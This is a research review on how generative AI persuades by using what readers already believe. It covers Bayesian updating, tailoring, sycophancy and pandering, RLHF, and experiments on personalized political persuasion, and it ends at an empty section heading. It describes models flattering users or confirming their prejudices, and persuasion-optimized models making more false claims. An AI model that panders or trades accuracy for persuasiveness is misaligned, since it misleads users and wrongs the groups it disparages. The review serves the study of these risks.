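# How generative AI uses what audiences already believe to persuade them

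## What audience priors are and how a message can use them

Generative AI systems can write a different text for every reader. They often have some information about that reader from a stored profile, earlier conversations, or just the way the person phrased the question. Speakers and advertisers have always tried to start from what their audience already thinks. A chatbot can do this for one person at a time and at almost no cost. It can also take the easier course of telling people that they were right all along.

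An audience prior is what a person or group believes, values or expects before a message arrives. The word comes from probability theory, where a prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. In persuasion the term is broader and includes moral values and trust in the source.

### The same evidence, two readers

Suppose Anna wants her country to admit more legal immigrants and Ben wants it to admit fewer. Part of their disagreement is about whether immigration makes the country as a whole richer. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Both then read a report in which economists conclude that it does. Both think there is a 60% chance that economists would publish such a report if the claim were true, and a 20% chance if it were false.

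Under Bayes' rule, the new belief equals the prior multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the total probability of seeing the evidence.

Anna: (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 92%

Ben: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

Both readers moved towards the report's position, and Ben moved further because he started further away. He still thinks the claim is more likely false than true. So two people who still disagree after reading the same thing may both have taken it into account.

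The figures 0.6 and 0.2 are also beliefs that readers already hold, and they matter as much as the prior on the claim itself. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, gives the example of climate sceptics who think scientists would announce warming almost regardless of the facts, with probability 0.99 if it is real and 0.98 if it is not. A sceptic who gives warming a 1% chance before the announcement would give it 1.01% afterwards. If Ben felt that way about economists, the report would take him from 20% to 20.2%. If he thought economists publish such reports mainly to cover up bad news, the report would lower his belief in the claim.

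How far shared evidence can drive people apart depends on how much else they disagree about. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) cites a result that, in a precise sense, rules this out for readers who differ only in their priors on a single question. It also shows that, across several linked questions, the same public evidence can push readers apart on all of them at once. *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on online debate, describes a related model in which background beliefs, such as how reliable a source is, decide which way a piece of evidence pushes. These models are limited as accounts of psychology because, as Coppock points out, people may hold any beliefs about what evidence means, so Bayes' rule can accommodate a movement of any size in either direction. The Bayesian framework is still useful here because it separates what Ben thinks about immigration from what he thinks about the people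 telling him about it, and a persuader can work on either.

### Tailoring and confirmation

Tailoring means changing a message based on information about its recipient. Researchers also call it personalization or, in politics, microtargeting. Someone who wants Ben to accept more immigration might leave the report aside and appeal to his loyalty to his country, arguing that immigrants keep its economy strong. *Changing Americans' Attitudes about Immigration* (Voelkel, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found that an argument of this kind raised Americans' support for legal immigration, with or without economic facts attached. Someone who wants Anna to accept less immigration might appeal to her concern for the poor and argue that newcomers compete with the lowest-paid workers. In each case the persuader uses one of the reader's priors to try to change the reader's view of immigration.

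Confirmation is content that supports what the recipient already believes, whether or not it is true. Ben, who has doubts about immigration, asks a chatbot whether it is good for the country and reads that his doubts are well founded. Anna, who favors immigration, asks the same question and reads that the benefits are clear. Neither changes sides, though both may become more confident in their views. Giving users different answers to the same question to suit their inferred views is called pandering.

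Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that a reader who cannot check a source directly will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit what the reader already expects. Suppose Anna and Ben try a chatbot they know nothing about. Each thinks it equally likely to be good, and right nine times in ten, or useless, and right half the time. It answers that immigration makes the country richer, which Anna already thought likely and Ben doubted. By Bayes' rule, Anna now puts the chance that the chatbot is good at about 60%, and Ben at about 34%. A firm that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its customers' priors, even when everyone would be better off without the slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the slant shrinks when customers also get independent evidence of the truth.

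Confirmation is often harmless, and if Anna has her facts right, a chatbot should agree with her. Sycophancy is a narrower failing, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the facts or sound judgment warrant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes inappropriate agreement, where the model goes along with the user although the situation called for a correction, a caveat or some resistance. Under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), a model can be sycophantic while saying only true things if it affirms the user instead of exercising independent judgment, but warmth or politeness alone does not qualify.

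The boundary with tailoring is less clear than these definitions suggest, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds it unclear in the research literature too. A chatbot adapts to Ben when it writes in the plain style he likes, but also when it gives him the conclusion he likes. A single message can both agree with Ben that a country owes its own citizens first loyalty and use that belief to argue for more visas. The two uses differ in how far they move the reader from their original view.

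### Stereotypes about the audience, prejudices in the audience

A stereotype is a generalized belief about the members of a social group, and it can enter this subject at two quite different places.

One is the system's guess about its reader. If all a system knows about Ben is that he is 61 and lives in the country, it may produce the loyalty argument because people like him supposedly respond to it. The loyalty argument above was also a guess, based only on Ben's opinion on immigration. Such guesses can be poor. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that most American liberals and conservatives shared the same top moral value, care and compassion. They also found that climate messages built on a wrong guess about a person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

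Prejudice-congruent content supports a hostile or stereotyped belief that the recipient already holds about a group. Suppose Ben believes that most immigrants are criminals, and a chatbot gives him anecdotes that support this belief. The content wrongs immigrants, who are not in the conversation.

A system can misjudge Ben badly without writing anything hostile about anyone. It can also feed a prejudice that he stated himself, which requires no guessing. Because the two problems can occur separately, we may learn little about one from an experiment that tests for the other. The worst case is probably a system that does both, assuming from Ben's age and address that he dislikes immigrants and then writing a message that appeals to that dislike.

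### How a language model learns from what people prefer

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to turn this model into a chatbot. Developers first train the model on questions paired with answers, so that it responds in that form. They then collect preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single score predicting how well people will like it. Finally, the chatbot model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

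In a standard reward model, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one answer scores higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores higher by 2, about 88%. Researchers can therefore look for a bias towards agreement by comparing the average score of answers that agree with the user to the average score of those that don't. The difference is the reward gap for agreement.

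Lambert stresses that a preference label marks an answer only as better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. If Ben picks the answer that casts doubt on the benefits of immigration, the label is the same whether he found it better argued or just liked its conclusion. Lambert also lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, given the worry about sycophancy. RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. Developers also use AI models to supply many of the labels, and for mathematics and similar subjects they can reward answers that a program has checked. It is hard to see how a program could check whether an answer about immigration is balanced, so training on such topics still has to rely largely on the preferences of people, or of models standing in for them.

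### Approval and engagement

An approval signal is a user's or rater's judgment that a response is good, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. An engagement signal is a behavioural measure of attention or use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. Companies can train models on either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists thumbs, continued conversation and returning the next day as candidate signals, but chooses a heart emoji that users can attach to a response, partly because hearts correlate with longer-term measures such as retention.

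Engagement and approval are correlated, but they are not interchangeable. Ben may spend an hour arguing with a chatbot that infuriates him, and give a heart to one that settled his question in ten seconds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content...*, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected political posts that users said they wanted less than those in a chronological feed. In a simulation that ranked posts by what users said they wanted, posts hostile to the reader's own side became rarer, but posts hostile to the other side stayed about as common. This suggests that moving from engagement to approval could leave the amount of content that fits users' prejudices largely unchanged, though the simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so it is weak evidence about a full platform.

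### How an experiment measures persuasion

In the Bayesian example, the report's effect on Ben was his new belief minus his old one, or 23 percentage points. Real experiments cannot measure the effect on one person this way, because nobody can observe Ben both with and without the report at the same time. Researchers instead randomly divide many people into a treatment group that receives the message and a control group that does not. They then ask everyone the same question. Random division makes the groups alike on average in everything else. If 46% of the treatment group and 41% of the control group favour more legal immigration, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points. When people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, researchers subtract the control group's average score from the treatment group's.

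Five points is a realistic figure. Coppock (2021), in a later draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, gives it as typical for a newspaper opinion piece or a video advertisement, with a third to a half of the effect remaining ten days later. He also finds that the same argument usually moves supporters and opponents of a policy in the same direction and by similar amounts. The main exception is information about which groups support a policy. For example, learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. If Coppock is right about arguments, tailoring may help less than people think, because the argument that persuades Anna also persuades Ben.

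To measure the effect of tailoring, researchers need to compare a tailored message with an untailored one on the same subject, not just with a control group. If the tailored message beats the control group by 6 points and the untailored one beats it by 5, tailoring has added only one point. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 25 times as many participants as detecting a five-point one, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants. Averages can also hide the effect of messages that confirm what people already believe. If a chatbot makes people like Anna 5 points keener on immigration and an equal number of people like Ben 5 points less keen, the average effect is zero, although the two camps are now 10 points further apart. Researchers have to look at the camps separately to see this, or to see depolarization, in which the camps draw closer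 together.

These measures can be used to test whether knowing who Ben is makes a system better at persuading him. Confirmation raises a longer series of questions. Do chatbots shift their answers towards the user's views? Do users reward them for it, in ratings or return visits? Does it change what people believe, or how firmly they believe it? And does training on those rewards turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit? The last question depends heavily on the second, because if users don't reward agreement, training on their approval has nothing to amplify.

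## Experiments that gave the model personal details about the reader

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used live debates to test whether a few personal details make a chatbot more persuasive. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they recruited 900 Americans online and asked them for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each participant then had a ten-minute written debate with either another participant or GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's six details. The researchers told GPT-4 to use them to find arguments more likely to convince that participant.

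The topics were 30 American political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many participants defended a view they did not hold. Each participant rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted a move towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

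GPT-4 with the personal details was the most persuasive opponent. People who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without the details. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 26% to 161%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase would turn an even chance into about 64%. GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the details lowered them by 15.7%, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

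### What the details added in the debates

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal details to a human without them, so it combines the effect of changing the persuader with the effect of tailoring. Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplied the odds by about 1.22, and tailoring, by giving GPT-4 the details, multiplied them by a further 1.49. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly presents the combined figure as the advantage of personalization over a persuader without personal data.

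The original article reported that this second step was statistically significant, meaning that a difference so large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the details had no effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is about 7%. If plain GPT-4 had an even chance of bringing someone above a given level of agreement, the version with the details would have about a 60% chance, but anything from 49% to 69% fits the data. Only 150 people debated each version. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal details could out-argue ordinary people in this format, but weak evidence that the details were the reason.

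It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal details. Salvi and colleagues compared the texts on length, readability, emotional tone, use of pronouns and signs of analytical thinking. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than the human debaters, but its style was much the same with and without the details. The researchers describe the mechanism as an open question, but suspect that the details affected which issues GPT-4 raised. In a debate on school uniforms, for example, it might raise cost with an unemployed reader and discipline with a conservative one.

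The debates differed from most persuasion in two ways. First, about three-quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 recognized that they were debating an AI. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI conceded more, though adjusting for this belief changed the main result little. Second, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for in every condition except the one where GPT-4 tailored its arguments. Having to defend a position may persuade people of it, which cannot happen when they only read a message.

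In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Only one of their twelve comparisons involved a personalized model, and it came from these debates. We can therefore learn very little about tailoring from research that compares AI with humans.

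### Tailored messages against generic ones

A more direct test is to have the same model write about the same issue with and without personal details about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) did this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, using GPT-4 as of July 2023 and 8,587 American participants. Each participant outside the control group read one message of about 200 words on renewable energy, digital privacy, sanctions on China or support for NATO.

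The researchers asked every participant for ten personal details, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. About 64% of participants read a message that GPT-4 wrote using between one and nine of their details. The researchers told GPT-4 to fit the arguments, tone and style to the person without mentioning the details. Another 16% read a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote with instructions only to persuade "a person". A further 10% read a message tailored to false details, and the last 10% read nothing. The table gives the persuasive effect of each kind of message in percentage points.

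| Issue | Generic message | True details | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, with more weight on precise estimates | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The generic message was significantly more persuasive than the tailored one on China and NATO. The tailored message did better on digital privacy, but not significantly. No message was persuasive on renewable energy, perhaps because support was already very high. Across all four issues, the generic and tailored messages did not differ significantly. Each extra personal detail added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and no single detail worked better than the others.

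Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with a different design. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with GPT-4, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. They first asked for each participant's opinion and then had GPT-4 argue against it. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that drew on details such as their religion, income, home town and party. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which also had their details. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

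Nearly all the treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did significantly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

In one of the two conversations, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. It asked participants about their experiences and conflicting beliefs, and was instructed not to offer new arguments. The researchers had expected this version to work best, but its effects were the weakest and least consistent of the four, and it did not significantly change attitudes on immigration.

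Argyle and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, summarize the main argument that each participant had received. When they mapped the summaries by similarity, those from the different treatments overlapped heavily, although the wording of the full texts differed. They took this as a sign that the experiment had isolated tailoring from the quality of the arguments. The overlap may also help explain why tailoring added so little. If personal details help by leading the model to talk about different issues, as Salvi and colleagues suspect, they may not have helped much here. However, the map cannot show whether each reader got the argument that suited them best.

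### The cost of a wrong profile

Hackenburg and Margetts included the false details as a check. If a message written for somebody else works just as well, the effect cannot come from a match with the reader. On digital privacy, messages based on true and false details did equally well, but on NATO, the message based on false details had almost no effect. Across the four issues, messages based on false details were about half as persuasive as generic ones, a significant difference.

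Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, made the same three-way comparison with real money. They gave Americans a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities after reading a short social media post for each. GPT-4.5 preview, a model from February 2025, wrote three of the posts, and people wrote the other three. Each set contained a generic post, one written for the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one written for the reverse of that profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

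In the first study, with 658 participants, posts tailored to the reader's true profile raised no more money than generic posts, but they raised more than posts tailored to a false profile. Among people who gave anything, the truly tailored posts received a share of the donations 3.8 percentage points larger than the falsely tailored ones. In the second study, with 642 participants, truly tailored posts did raise more than generic ones. People gave 13.7% of their bonus to the average truly tailored post, 11.1% to a generic one and 11.0% to a falsely tailored one. True tailoring raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than a generic appeal, and this time false tailoring raised almost as much as a generic appeal.

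It is unclear how much of that gain came from AI. Both studies used the same AI-written posts, but the second had different readers and new human posts, written by 164 members of the public for people like themselves, with $10 prizes for the best. The donation figures above combine the AI and human posts. The researchers found no sign that tailoring worked differently for the two, but that does not show that it worked for the AI posts alone. When participants in the second study rated the AI posts for persuasiveness, the truly tailored and generic ones scored almost the same, 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, while the falsely tailored ones scored 4.55.

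An experiment that compared only true and false profiles would therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring, since part of the gap comes from the harm done by the false profile. That harm also matters to anyone who has to guess a reader's details. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, a false profile reduced persuasion by about 3 points compared with a generic message. If a correct profile added 1 point, a system would have to guess correctly more than three-quarters of the time to do better than a generic message.

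### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

These experiments all paid their participants. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) instead ran advertisements on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and counted likes, shares, comments and other interactions. They had three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, write advertisements for newspaper articles, then ran the best ones for a single travel article in the United Kingdom. They used a generic version and versions tailored to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Some tailored versions changed the tone, some added themes the group might like, and some stressed different parts of the article.

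None of these strategies significantly increased engagement overall. Among women, 27% of those reached engaged with an advertisement in a tone meant for them, compared with 21% for the generic one, but 26% engaged with a picture that had no text. The only significant effect within a particular group was that a tone meant for older adults reduced their engagement to 14%, compared with 19% for the generic version. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults all preferred the generic advertisement.

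This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give. Meta's testing tool divides the audience into separate groups, but an algorithm then chooses who in each group sees the advertisement, favouring people likely to engage. The test also measured interaction with a travel advertisement, not a change of opinion.

The tailored text did change who saw the advertisement, an effect that a survey experiment would miss. When the researchers specified no audience, 63% of the people who saw the picture without text were men. An advertisement in a tone meant for women brought this down to 54%. But tailored text may also reach less of the group it is written for. Older adults made up 14% of the audience for the picture alone, but only 8% for two of the three versions written for them.

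### What could reconcile the results

Since its correction, the debate experiment disagrees less with the other studies. Its corrected interval runs from a slight loss to more than double the odds, which is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring and with none. The two studies of political messages compared many more people, and they make a large benefit unlikely for a single message from the GPT-4 of 2023 and 2024. They do not rule one out for newer models, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected that their result might be a lower bound.

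Debates may also offer more scope for tailoring than single messages, because a model can build on an argument that seems to be working. The experiment by Argyle and colleagues cannot show whether this is true, because GPT-4 had the personal details in both of their conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered in the next section, reports much larger experiments on conversation, with 76,977 participants. Conversation may also make personal details less useful, since Ben's age and address add little once he has explained why he wants less immigration. In the debates, though, participants were often defending a view they did not hold, so what they wrote was a poor guide to what they believed. The six details may have been more useful to GPT-4 there than in an ordinary conversation.

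The effect of tailoring also depends on how strong the generic message is. In the Hackenburg and Margetts experiment, GPT-4 had around 200 words and was free to use its strongest arguments. If the best argument for sanctions on China appeals to nearly everyone, a model that looks for one to suit a particular reader may choose a weaker one. This would explain why the tailored messages did worse on that issue. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at a time, so choosing the right argument for the person may matter more. None of these experiments tested this by varying the length of the message.

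Researchers disagree most about which kind of personal detail to use. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion, objected that Hackenburg and Margetts should have used psychological traits instead of simple demographic facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes their view that tailoring a message to a characteristic should not help if the person doesn't consider that characteristic important. For example, a 61-year-old may never think about politics in terms of age. In support of psychological tailoring, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages without personalization.

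Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but rarely know a voter's personality. They also point out that they measured changes in attitude directly. Some of the evidence for psychological tailoring rests instead on people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), for example, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to experience, a personality trait. Such ratings are only a rough guide to behaviour. In the donation study, the correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave was between 0.3 and 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

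Both sides of this exchange are discussing traits, which at best hint at what a person believes about the issue. Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 what the reader thought about the topic. Argyle and colleagues used the reader's opinion to decide which side GPT-4 should argue, but they did so for the generic messages too, so their comparison cannot show how much knowing that opinion helped. None of the three gave the model the reader's reasons in advance. Knowing that Ben distrusts economists or worries about housing would be more useful than knowing his age, party and job.

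In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave the model a different kind of information, the reader's bodily reactions during the conversation. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, which argued against opinions they held. In some conversations the model received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, which participants did not know during the first two of the four conversations. In those two, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. Across all four, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had the readings, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

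These effects are large, but the sample was very small, and the readings may not have caused them. The model received the readings only together with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, and otherwise received neither. When it had both, it also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which may have been enough to make it more persuasive. Giving the model the same instructions but another person's readings would help to separate these explanations, as the false profiles did in the studies of written messages.

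## A British study that compared tailoring with other ways to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models were more persuasive when told in advance what people thought about an issue and why. They compared this tailoring with several other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online experiments with British adults and 19 models. They reported 76,977 participants in the July 2025 preprint, but many of these people took part more than once. In the version later published in *Science*, they counted 42,357 different people.

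The researchers gave each participant one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing, taxation and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them of the position, and rated their agreement again afterwards. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

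A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. Around 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues had found no advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller and used an older model.

### Three forms of personalization

In the first experiment, the researchers added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. If Ben had rated a proposal for more work visas at 18 out of 100 and written that newcomers push up rents, the instructions would include both before the conversation began.

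In the second experiment, the researchers used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of them came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine further details, including age, party, political knowledge and how confident the person was in their opinion. A model could learn from these conversations how successful ones had used such details.

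The third form relied on a reward model for persuasion. The researchers built and used it as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would be.
3. When a new participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies.
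4. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score. The same thing happened at every turn.

This process did not train the chatbot, because the reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot could already write. The reward model's scores predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, whereas scores in RLHF predict how well people would like it.

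To personalize the reward model, the researchers included the participant's rating, reasons and nine details in about half of its training conversations. In the second and third experiments, they supplied this information for a random half of the new conversations. If the information showed that Ben worries about rents, the reward model might select a reply about housebuilding over one about crime.

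Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points, so adding it made them about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

The interval excludes zero, so tailoring did help. Earlier experiments were too small to detect such a gain reliably.

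The comparison leaves out tailoring that happens during the conversation. A chatbot without advance information could still respond to what Ben typed, including his rent if he brought up rents in his first message. The 0.43 points are the benefit of having such information beforehand. The benefit of adapting to what people write during the conversation is part of the 8.5 points, and the experiments cannot separate it from the rest.

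### What worked better than tailoring

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points, and how large the effect was without it.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Persuasion reward model, with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
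| Persuasion reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |

Changing the model's instructions took the fewest resources of these methods. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Seven other prompts each described a strategy from research on political persuasion, or a mixture of several. The information prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, was the most persuasive, with an average effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points.

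Two of the strategies did significantly worse than the basic prompt, and both start from the listener's own beliefs. One was moral reframing, which ties a position to values the audience already holds, as in the appeal to Ben's loyalty to his country. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before making an argument. Motivational interviewing, a similar technique, was the weakest treatment in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

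This does not contradict the finding of Voelkel and colleagues that a loyalty argument raised support for immigration, because that finding came from a comparison with a control group. The strategies may also be less effective when they come from a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathic, which would hurt deep canvassing in particular. They also say that their results apply only to these strategies as the models carried them out.

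The reward model helped most with open models, which anyone can download and modify. It added 2.32 points to the effect of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller version, which has 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Someone with a modest budget could therefore have matched the persuasiveness of a leading commercial model of the time. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The reward model helped commercial models less, possibly because the candidate replies it chose from were more alike.

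Larger models were generally more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. But among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The difference probably came from the later stages of training, which OpenAI does not describe in detail.

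### Why facts seemed to matter

To find out what the more persuasive conversations had in common, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The information prompt led to the most claims. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

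Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a very wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers estimated that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested. They conclude that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them large amounts of relevant information.

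This account is plausible, but the number of claims cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers randomized the prompts, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone or order of the arguments. The reward model raised the number of claims in the open models' conversations by only 1.15. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the reward model added. It may have picked out better claims, or replies that were better in some other way.

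A later comparison with human experts gives the account some support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were again instructed to provide information, and they moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can write and how fast, although making replies shorter and slower changes more than the number of facts in them.

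Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Prompting the models to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported it. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain more from knowing who already agrees with it than from knowing how to argue with those who don't.

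### The cost in accuracy

Many of the facts were wrong. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings again agreed well with those of the two fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

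The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and personal information used in each. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the position at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

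The study does not show that the false claims themselves persuaded people. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. In one version of the second experiment, the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the simplest reading is that a model told to produce many facts starts to produce doubtful ones, and that readers who cannot check them during a nine-minute conversation respond to sound and doubtful claims alike.

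### What a small average can hide

A chatbot that knew nothing about Ben in advance would have had nearly the same measured effect. As far as the experiments can explain that effect, most of it came from information that would have suited any reader.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as evidence for Coppock's broader view that people respond to political arguments in much the same way.

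Another explanation is that people do differ in what persuades them, but the models were poor at working out how. The wrong-profile experiments show that a badly matched message can be less persuasive, and if tailoring helps in some cases and hurts in others, the average gain will be small. The reward model was the most serious attempt to solve this problem, since it learned from the opinion changes of people whose details it had been given. It still had to choose from about a dozen replies, and none of them may have suited Ben.

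The effect on individuals could also differ greatly from the average. If tailoring added 4.3 points for one person in ten and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would still be 0.43. Those people might have an unusual reason for their opinion that a generic argument would not address. A persuader who could identify them would gain much more from tailoring than the average. To find such a group, researchers would have to specify in advance who they expect to be in it, then compare tailored and generic conversations among those people. Even in an experiment as large as this one, that would leave few participants for detecting a small difference.

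### Persuasion outside a paid survey

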